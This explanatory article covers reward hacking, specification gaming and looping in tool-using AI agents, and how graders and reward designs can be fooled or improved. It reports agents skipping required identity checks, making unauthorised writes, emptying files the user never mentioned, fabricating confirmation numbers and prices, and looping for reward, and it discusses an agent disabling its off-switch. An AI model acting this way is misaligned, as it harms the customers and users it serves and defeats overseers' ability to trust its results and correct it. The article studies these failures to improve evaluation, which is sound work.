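# Reward hacking and inefficient looping in agents: why a correct end state can still be undesirable

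## What does it mean to reach the right end state in the wrong way?

An AI agent is a system, now usually a language model connected to tools, that takes an action, observes the result and repeats until it stops. Companies use agents to change flight bookings, fix software bugs and search the web. The usual way to score an agent is to check the end result, such as whether the refund is in the database or the tests pass. An agent can pass this check and still have behaved badly. It may have run the same lookup dozens of times, guessed until something worked, broken a rule on the way, or carried on long after finishing the job. Researchers call some of this behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking, which roughly means meeting an objective as written but missing its purpose. They treat some of it as ordinary inefficiency, and the distinction isn't always clear.

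### How an agent runs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the cycle in a short piece of pseudocode. On each pass, the model reasons about the current state and chooses an action, the environment executes the action and returns an observation, and the program adds all of this to the state. The program then checks whether to stop. If a verifier (a test, checker or judge that accepts or rejects a result) passes the state, the run ends in success. If the program detects no progress over a window of three steps, it marks the run as stuck and hands it to a human. The run also ends if it uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, or reaches a step limit, which is fifty by default. Only the verifier checks whether the task is done, so the other exits are needed to stop an agent that never satisfies it.

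The trajectory is the full, ordered record of every action, observation and message in one run. The end state is the condition of the environment when the run stops. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write "Your flight has been booked" at the end of its transcript, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The measured end state is the part of the environment that a grader checks, which is rarely all of it. Outcome grading scores a run only by its final answer or measured end state.

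A reward is the number that a run earns, in training or on a test. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has database tools and a written policy to follow. Their reward is a product:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, or do whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The agent scores 1 if its only change to the database is returning the bottle, with the refund on the right card, and its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The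 number of times it reads the database doesn't affect the score. A score like this is a proxy reward, which is the quantity the grader computes as a stand-in for what the designer wants.

### Why graders look at the end state

An end state is easy to check. According to Anthropic's guide, graders written as code are fast, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. Yao and colleagues did the work for this in advance, writing each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one database outcome. They also ran every retail task more than forty times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguity. An agent can then be graded by comparing two databases, without a person having to read and judge the conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) studies how consistently agents behave, and it uses the same benchmark because the criteria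 for success are unambiguous.

The other reason is that most tasks can be done well in many ways. Anthropic warns against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not think of.

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played its famous Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Players learn when very young to play a "shoulder hit" only on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo broke this convention by playing one on the fifth. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move ended up winning the game, but a grader that compared each move with expert practice would have marked it down.

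Dharna and colleagues point out that the process that rewards a result whether or not it has a precedent also produces exploits. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use Move 37 as their example of a welcome surprise. They put welcome and unwelcome surprises on a single spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell the two apart.

End-state grading lets an agent take any route, as long as it reaches the end state the test expects. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and that the test marked the run as a failure. Anthropic thinks the solution was better for the user. That may well be true, though an airline might object to it.

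Checking the database also requires a known right answer for each task, which benchmarks have but live services usually lack, so companies have a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, applied both methods to 2,160 runs on τ²-bench and found that they agreed on only 56.2% of them. A model's judgment of the transcript is therefore a poor substitute for checking the database, even though the database check has its own faults.

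### The booking example

Suppose an agent works for an airline, and a customer asks it to move a booking to a new date. The airline requires an identity check before any change. Here are five ways the run could go.

- Run A takes four calls. The agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the booking, finds a seat on the new date and makes the change.
- Run B ends with the same change, but first the agent repeats one lookup forty times and gets the same reply each time.
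- In run C the agent never looks up which booking belongs to the customer. It tries booking references one after another until one opens, which happens to be the right one, and then changes the date.
- Run D skips the identity check.
- In run E the agent makes the change, checks that it worked, checks again, and never stops checking.

All five leave the same row in the database, so outcome grading gives runs A to D the same score. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) criticises agent benchmarks in general for counting a success in twenty turns the same as a success in three, and for scoring an agent that bypasses authorisation the same as one that follows every required step. Yao and colleagues concede that a full score on their own benchmark might be necessary but not sufficient for a good run, because the agent could process a return without the explicit confirmation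 that the policy demands.

Run E is harder to score because the result depends on how the run ends. In τ-bench, an episode finishes when the simulated customer sends a stop signal, and an agent that keeps querying the database without returning to the customer will never receive one. The run then has to end some other way, normally by reaching a cap on steps. If the grader compares the databases as usual, run E passes, but if the test counts every capped run as a failure, run E fails even though its database is correct. The evaluation protocol in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a report on a language model, ends a τ²-bench run as soon as the agent meets the success condition, triggers a failure condition or reaches the turn limit. A test that really did stop at the first moment of success would end run E right after the change, so nobody would see that the agent didn't know when to stop.

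An agent can also reach the right end state without doing any work. In some τ-bench airline tasks, the user requests something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately without doing anything scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

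Run D is what Cao and colleagues call a corrupt success, meaning that the grader counts the run as successful although the agent broke a requirement along the way. By their count, 27–78% of reported successes on τ-bench are corrupt, depending on the model. Their six-part test checks whether the agent complied with policy, gave the customer accurate information, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. It does not cover efficiency, so the forty lookups in run B would lower a separate efficiency score, but the run would still count as a success.

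Graders can still check how an agent reached the outcome. Anthropic's own sample grader for a refund request checks that the ticket and the refund have the right status, but it also requires a call to an identity-verification tool and allows at most ten turns. A grader like this would fail run D, and probably run B too if each lookup counts as a turn.

### Loops before, after and in place of the goal

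A looping action repeats an earlier action and returns the same observation, so it adds no information. Run B contains thirty-nine looping actions, since only the first lookup added information. Run C contains none, however long it takes, because each reference that fails to open rules out one candidate. The agent in run C is doing a brute-force search, in which it produces many candidates with little guidance and keeps whichever one the verifier accepts.

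Run B loops before reaching the goal, whereas run E loops after it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction in its list of ten ways that agents fail. It defines a step loop as repeating earlier steps without justification, and a termination miss as continuing after the task is complete, possibly without end. Repetition like run B's is easy to find in practice. Cao and colleagues had a model rate agents' efficiency from 0 to 1. Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 0.89 on the retail tasks and 0.76 on the airline tasks, and they attributed the lower airline score to repeated identical calls.

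An agent can also repeat a rewarded step instead of reaching the goal. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to steer a boat in the computer game Coast Runners by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a reward. The designers wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible, and to help it along, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks on the track. This made circling the most rewarding behaviour, so the boat went in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. None of the five bookings goes like this, but an agent that earned a little reward for each lookup might keep looking things up and never change the date.

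When people talk about "success through an infinite loop", they can only be describing a run that loops after it has already succeeded, as in run E, or a run that a cap cuts off while the database happens to be in the right state. If the loop in run B never ended, the agent would never change the booking, just as a boat that circles forever never crosses the finish line. A run that is cut off can pass even when the agent loops before the goal, if the task requires the database to stay unchanged. An agent stuck on a lookup changes nothing, so it can pass for the same reason that the do-nothing agent passes.

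### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over next to the blue one, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

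Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the agent exploits a reward or a score. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. This condition is so strict that, if the agent may follow any policy, including policies that choose actions partly at random, two reward functions can satisfy it only if one of them is constant. A reward that is the same whatever the agent does can't teach it anything, so nearly every useful score is hackable in principle. This result doesn't show how often agents will find the hack.

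The term "reward hacking" is also ambiguous about timing, because people use it both for learning to exploit a flawed reward during training and for exploiting flaws in a task after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves the term for the first and calls the second deployment-time specification gaming. A post on the forum LessWrong, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, draws much the same distinction and argues that either can occur without the other. A model may learn to flatter people because flattery scored well in training, which exploits the reward without cheating on any task. Conversely, training on documents about reward hacking can make a model cheat at tasks even though no flawed reward ever reinforced cheating.

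The model's motives may not matter much to someone running an evaluation. NIST, the US standards institute, argued in 2025 that what matters there is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, because any unintended solution can mean that the test isn't measuring what its designers think. That standard is hard to apply to the bookings. The airline presumably intended the identity check that run D skips. But in run B the agent changed the date as the airline wanted, and no one had told it not to make forty lookups. The definitions alone won't settle whether any of runs B to E is specification gaming or reward hacking, since they depend on an intended result that the airline never fully wrote down.

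## If the end state is right, what can still be wrong?

At least four things can be wrong with a run that leaves the right row in the database. The grader may have checked only part of the environment and missed damage elsewhere. The agent may have broken a requirement about how to do the task, such as asking permission first. It may have succeeded by luck, which makes the result poor evidence about the next run. Or it may never stop running after that. Each fault can occur without the others, and they need different remedies.

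### The check covers too little of the world

Suppose the airline charges a fee for changing a date. The agent sends the charge to a payment company, the reply gets lost, and the agent tries again. The customer has paid twice, but the booking row is the same as in run A. The standard defence is to attach a unique key to each charge so that the payment system ignores a repeat. This works only if the agent reuses the key when it retries.

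Run B has a milder version of the problem. Its thirty-nine wasted lookups cost money and keep the customer waiting, but the booking table shows neither the expense nor the delay. If the first booking to open in run C had been a stranger's, reading it would not have changed the table, but it would have put the stranger's name and travel plans in the agent's transcript.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of damage in coding agents. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. The script must not append the same content again if someone runs it twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the source file after copying it. This left nothing to append a second time, but the user had not asked the agent to touch that file. Each task comes with two programs that inspect the environment after the run. One checks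 whether the agent completed the task, and the other checks whether it caused a particular harm. Frontier agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm.

These rates don't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues had a model reword ordinary tasks, up to five times each, until an agent both completed the task and caused the harm, and picked 150 of the 1,046 cases they found. They then tested different, stronger agents, so the failures do carry over between models.

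Their harm test checks only the end state, so a grader can catch this kind of fault without the trajectory by checking more of the end state. But somebody has to think of everything worth checking.

### Penalising side effects that nobody listed

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to avoid writing that list by deducting reward for any change to the world. The reward for the task is meant to outweigh the deductions for changes the task needs.

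*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a gridworld, a tiny simulated room made of squares. A box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where nobody can get it out. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back afterward. The reward covers only reaching the goal quickly, so an ordinary agent pushes the box into the corner.

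At each step, the penalised reward is

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. An agent making an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but it won't break a vase to save a second.

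If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause. In one gridworld, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent takes the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was. The designer could instead use the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. But then an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt will collect the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a "stepwise inaction" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. To catch delayed effects, they also simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on.

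The designer also has to choose $d$. The simplest choice is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. This fails in the box room, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it, so strictly speaking both pushes are irreversible and both get the maximum penalty. Breaking one vase would also cost as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability fixes this by averaging the loss over all states:

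$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\ell(y),\qquad \ell(y)=\max\{0,\ \rho(\text{baseline},y)-\rho(\text{current},y)\}$$

The sum runs over all $n$ states $y$, and $\rho(x,y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). The loss $\ell(y)$ is how much harder $y$ is to reach from the current state than from the baseline state. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box anywhere else unreachable. This causes a much larger loss than pushing it to the right, so the agent takes the longer path.

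Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reaching states with earning rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), starts from a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$ that have nothing to do with the task. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward of that kind the agent could still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

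$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)},\qquad \text{Scale}(s)=\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to stand in for the things people care about. Random goals work because most goals get harder when the box is stuck. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off-switch gains ability. AUP with a planning model passed all five of their gridworld tests, whereas relative reachability failed two.

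A version without a planning model failed the off-switch test. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch before shutdown. If it disables the switch on the first step, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that did nothing could still disable the switch on the second. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-0.996)=250$ at the discount factor used, 0.996 per step.

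AUP also wouldn't help much with the bookings. A lookup leaves the database as it would be if the agent had done nothing, so run B gets no penalty for repeating it. Run D makes the same change as run A, so it gets the same penalty. AUP can penalize the second charge to the customer only if the agent's model of the world includes the customer's money. Even then, AUP protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, while the double charge mostly reduces the customer's.

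Work since 2025 has extended the method more than it has answered that criticism. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses AUP in a design for agents that accept correction, and adapts it to agents that can't observe the whole state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but tries to penalise only the harmful changes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though somebody presumably still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents at evaluation time, for example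 by replacing real tools with simulated ones. Some also add guards that block calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

### Requirements about the history

The airline requires the identity check before the change. If the agent in run D ran the check afterwards, it would still have broken the rule, but the booking row would be correct, so nobody could detect the violation by inspecting the bookings.

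A reward on the final state, $R(s_T)$, depends only on the state at the last step $T$, so two runs that end in the same state must get the same score. A reward on the trajectory, $R(\tau)$ with $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,\ldots,s_T)$, can also depend on the earlier states and actions. The airline could set $R(\tau)=1$ if the date is correct and the identity check came before the change, and 0 otherwise. Run A then scores 1 and run D scores 0, although $R(s_T)$ is the same for both.

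Permission is the most common requirement of this kind. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests it on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the writes (actions that change something) that the user has authorised. Any other write is "collateral damage":

$$CD(\tau)=\text{set}(W(\tau))\setminus(A_{\text{explicit}}\cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

$W(\tau)$ contains the successful writes in the trajectory, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains what the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ adds a few bookkeeping writes. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, and two emails match. The agent should ask which one. If it guesses correctly instead, a check of the final state passes, even though the agent didn't know whether the user wanted that email sent.

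Across eleven models, 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal also included an unauthorised write. This figure is somewhat inflated because the ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as reaching the goal. On the remaining tasks, it was 4.1%. It may also be hard to teach agents to ask, since none of the trained variants in *Small agents should know what their tools do* learned to do so when a request named an ambiguous contact.

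A grader can have the whole trajectory and still ignore parts of it. The check in *Task Success Is Not Enough* ignores reads, so it would miss the forty lookups in run B and the guessed references in run C. It also compares sets, which contain each item only once, so two identical charges would count as one authorised write. The separate goal check replays every write in order, so it could catch the second charge, but only if the task's author had included a condition on the customer's balance.

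An agent could also make the right booking but give the customer a confirmation number that doesn't exist. Cao and colleagues require the agent's actions to follow the policy at every step, and they apply similar conditions to what it tells the customer. One false statement fails the run, even if the agent later corrects it. They found that GPT-5 sometimes promised an action after the customer confirmed it and then never made the tool call. Mistral-Large-3 made up prices, confirmation numbers and flight details, and reported data faithfully in only 45% of airline runs.

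### What a step-by-step reward cannot express

In reinforcement learning, designers usually score each step as it happens and add up the scores. The standard choice is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A reward like this can depend on more than the final state, unlike $R(s_T)$. For example, the airline could deduct a little for every call, which would make run B score lower than run A.

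A reward that depends only on the current state and action has trouble with run D, where the agent changed the date without checking the customer's identity. If the state contains only the booking row, changing the date is the same action in the same state whether or not the agent checked first, so the airline can't penalise the unchecked change without also penalising the checked one. The airline could instead reward each identity check made before the date changes. Run A would then score higher than run D, but an agent that checked the same customer's identity a hundred times would score higher than both, because the state doesn't record that the first check took place.

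Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Always going left is acceptable and so is always going up, but mixing them isn't. If a reward makes both strategies optimal, then left and up must both be best moves on any square that both strategies visit. A strategy that combines best moves is also optimal, so the reward can't exclude the mixture. The same problem occurs with only two states and two actions when the agent must use each action in exactly one state.

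Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable strategies. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these tasks couldn't be expressed as a reward. The problem therefore isn't limited to contrived cases, though their environments were small, typically with four states and three actions. However, they found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward when one exists and reports failure when none does.

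The result depends on what the state contains. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment. If the state on the grid also includes the direction of the first move, a reward can penalise any change of direction. If the airline adds an "identity verified" flag to the state, a reward can penalise changing the date while the flag is off. Adding information in this way is called state augmentation, and it is common in software. Cao and colleagues, for example, include authentication status in their model of the session. A designer can also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any given set of deterministic strategies (those without randomness), some multidimensional reward can pick out that set.

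### Can a log turn every path into an end state?

If a flag can record one fact about the past, a complete log can record all of them. Let $h_T$ be that log, and let the new final state be $\tilde s_T=(s_T,h_T)$. The designer can then define $\tilde R(\tilde s_T)=R(\tau)$, which turns every reward on a trajectory into a reward on a final state. On this view, only end states matter, and a grader that misses run D only needs a database that records more.

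A commenter made this objection to *consequentialism and corrigibility*, a post by Steven Byrnes on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety discussion. The commenter imagined a logbook that records every event as it happens, and added that the real world is full of records that nobody could falsify consistently.

The objection is true, but it doesn't make the airline's job easier. A log of run D shows a lookup, a search for a seat and a change of date. To identify what is wrong, someone has to add the rule that an identity check must come first. Deciding what the log must show therefore takes as much work as specifying $R(\tau)$. Keeping everything wouldn't remove the need to choose the few facts that matter. With ten possible actions at each step, a run of twenty steps can go in $10^{20}$ ways, and Abel and colleagues give this kind of growth as a reason why rewards on whole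 histories may be impractical for learning.

The log also has to be accurate. Byrnes replied to the commenter that if the agent can tamper with the log, it will, since that is a way to get the final state it wants. If nobody can tamper with the log, he sees little point in calling this a preference about the final state, because the agent has a preference about history and the log is how its designers implemented it. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but the one about history is much more informative about what the designers have to get right.

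Byrnes was writing about corrigibility, by which he means that an AI lets people shut it off or change its goals. He contrasts "humans will remain in control" with "humans will eventually wind up in control". An AI could satisfy the second by taking control now and handing it back much later. Similarly, if the airline's agent charges the customer twice and refunds the extra payment a week later, the final balance is right, but the customer was short of money for a week. Byrnes suggests giving an AI preferences about other things as well as results, as people have. He admits that he doesn't know how to make it reliably learn a concept like "remain in control". The commenter who had raised the logbook worried that a capable planner would learn to fool whatever recognises the concept.

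Allowing preferences about history also creates a problem. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour is optimal for some preference over histories, since, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, the agent might rate that history above every other. Byrnes gives the example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same choices. This looks self-defeating if the customer cares about which pizza arrives, but it makes sense if the customer enjoys making the waiter run. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's wider conclusion about advanced AI, but the point about histories still matters here because Run B is optimal for an agent that likes lookups. To call Run B wasteful, a grader has to start from what the airline and the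 customer want, since $R(\tau)$ only records those preferences.

### A lucky success is weak evidence

Sometimes a run does no damage and gives the customer exactly what they wanted, but the agent used a method that would often fail. Suppose a customer has two bookings and wants to move one of them. A careful agent picks the right one 95% of the time, and an agent that guesses picks it 50% of the time. One success multiplies the odds that the agent is careful by only $0.95/0.5=1.9$, while five in a row multiply them by about 25. Reading a single transcript could be a faster way to tell, because it would show whether the agent looked at both bookings before choosing.

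Run D works out well because the caller was the customer. Using the same method, the agent would hand the booking to an impostor. The airline can't discover this from a test in which every caller is genuine, however many times it repeats the test.

Cao and colleagues ran each task four times to measure how consistently agents succeed. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but in all four attempts on only 58% of the tasks. When they also required all four runs to pass their six-part test, the figure fell to 24%. One good run is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent follows the rules every time. Their figures don't show whether a run that breaks a rule predicts a wrong result later, which would be more direct evidence.

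They also found that some runs passed by accident because of how the test worked. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry out the action.

How much luck matters depends on what happens to the bad guesses. If a reliable verifier rejects every wrong candidate before it does any harm, a guessing agent may be acceptable, though verifiers are often less reliable than they look. In run C, the verifier is the airline's own system, which confirms that a booking exists but not that it belongs to this customer.

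### The run may never stop

Everything so far assumes a final state to grade. If run E never ends, there is no last step $T$, so $R(s_T)$ is undefined.

Program verification, the part of computer science that proves things about programs, has long distinguished partial from total correctness. A program is *partially correct* if its result is right whenever it finishes, and *totally correct* if it also always finishes. A program that loops forever is partially correct for any task, because it never finishes with a wrong answer. Run E is partially correct in this sense, and a version of run B would be too if the lookups never ended and the date never changed.

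A related distinction, between safety and liveness properties, applies to the whole run. A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, such as the agent changing a booking without an identity check. If a run violates it, a grader can point to the step where that happened. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the date changing or the run ending. No finite record can prove a violation of liveness by itself. After two hundred checks, the agent in run E might still stop at the next step. A deterministic program that returns to exactly the same state must loop forever, but an agent's transcript usually grows with every call, so its full state doesn't repeat exactly.

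In practice, designers replace "eventually" with a fixed limit. The tests in *Task Success Is Not Enough* stop an agent after sixteen steps. "The run ends within sixteen steps" is a safety property, and a grader can check it. But the limit also cuts off slow agents that would have finished, and the record doesn't show whether a stopped agent was one of them.

An agent can obey every prohibition by doing nothing, and side-effect penalties can push it in this direction. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equals the whole of $\text{Scale}(s)$, and the net reward for reaching the goal is $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the net reward is negative, so the agent does no damage but never finishes the task.

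Designers can have good reasons to not want an agent to care how long it runs. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so that they won't resist shutdown to run longer. Taken literally, this proposal produces an agent with no preference between run A, with four calls, and run B, with more than forty. An airline that used such an agent would need another way to keep runs short.

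## When does the reward itself pay an agent to loop?

Many ordinary reward functions give an agent more total reward for looping than for finishing. This can happen whenever the agent can collect a reward, go back to where it was and collect the same reward again.

### A small reward that repeats

An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, so a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value. Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal worth 10, and reaching the goal ends the run. The agent could instead go round a four-step cycle that pays 1 at the end of each lap. The two plans are worth

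$$V_{\text{goal}}=10\gamma^5,\qquad V_{\text{cycle}}=\gamma^4+\gamma^8+\gamma^{12}+\cdots=\frac{\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^4}$$

| Discount $\gamma$ | Value of finishing | Value of circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.97 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 0.98 | 9.0 | 11.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 24.4 |

The goal and the cycle are the same in every row. Circling becomes the better plan once the discount reaches about 0.973, because later laps count for more. A designer could lower the discount, but then distant goals would have almost no value. At 0.9, a goal worth 10 that is a hundred steps away is worth less than 0.0003 now. Raising the reward for the goal works better in this example, since anything above about 25.6 beats the cycle at a discount of 0.99. Without discounting, the value of the cycle grows without limit, so no finite reward for the goal can beat it.

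A step limit makes the cycle finite but doesn't remove the incentive to loop. With no discounting and a limit of fifty steps, going straight to the goal earns 10 and circling until the end earns 12. An agent that can tell how many steps remain does best by circling eleven times, which takes 44 steps, and then walking to the goal, for a total of 21. A grader that checks only the end state would record a normal success.

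### When length makes no difference

In a milder version of the problem, the reward neither favours nor discourages looping. If the agent's only reward is 10 for succeeding at the end, with no discount and no penalty for each step, it earns 10 whether it takes five steps or 500. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it would earn about 9.5 for five steps and 0.07 for 500.

This kind of reward is common in training language models. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) uses it as a baseline. The model makes several attempts at the same task, the trainer compares their final scores, and every token in an attempt gets the same credit. Suppose an airline trained its booking agent this way, and run B, with its forty lookups, was the only success in its group. Training would then make all forty lookups more likely, along with the change of date. The airline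 could penalize each step, but step penalties have side effects, and agents also loop when the reward doesn't favor looping.

### A bicycle and two boats

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. To help it learn to reach the goal, they rewarded progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect this reward repeatedly. On a full loop, a bicycle moves away from the goal as far as it moves towards it, so looping produces a net reward only if the agent gains more reward by approaching than it loses by retreating.

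The circling bicycle never reached its target, but the project eventually succeeded. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) reports that the 1998 work used one neural network to balance the bicycle and another to steer it, and that the bicycle reached a target 1,000 metres from its starting point.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a boat in the game Coast Runners. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit each one just as it reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, and it didn't finish the course. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally. A better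 learning algorithm would therefore not have given the agent an incentive to stop looping.

Accounts of this case differ on where the reward came from, and the difference affects which remedies would have worked. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind describe the targets as an extra reward meant to help the agent towards the finish. OpenAI says the game itself gives points for targets and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward because it assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

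In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and colleagues reduced the boat race to a small track of squares. The designer wants the boat to sail clockwise laps, and the boat earns a reward whenever it enters an arrow-marked square in the clockwise direction. But it can also collect this reward by moving back and forth over a single arrow, without ever completing a lap. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms on a set of such environments and scored them with a separate performance function that the agents couldn't see. Both algorithms learned to collect the reward well but did badly on the hidden function wherever it differed from the reward. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for handling a badly specified reward.

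The gridworld has no finish line. After a hundred steps, a boat that had raced and one that had shuttled back and forth could be on the same square, so checking the end state wouldn't tell them apart. The bicycle and the Coast Runners boat looped instead of reaching the intended end state. These cases are good evidence that a reward can make looping more attractive than succeeding, but not that an agent can succeed by looping.

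### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

Researchers call an extra reward for progress, like the one for the bicycle, a shaping reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that lacked a particular form. In this form, the designer first chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any function that gives each state a number. Minus the distance to the goal is a natural choice. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

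$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the bicycle starts five metres from the goal, rides to four metres, then three, then back to four and five. A reward of 1 for each metre gained, with no penalty for metres lost, gives a total of 2 for this loop. With the potential above and no discounting, the four moves give $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$, so the total is zero.

The same thing happens on any path, because the sum telescopes. Over $T$ steps,

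$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

When the shaping rewards along a path are added up, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. On a cycle these are the same state, so without discounting the sum is zero.

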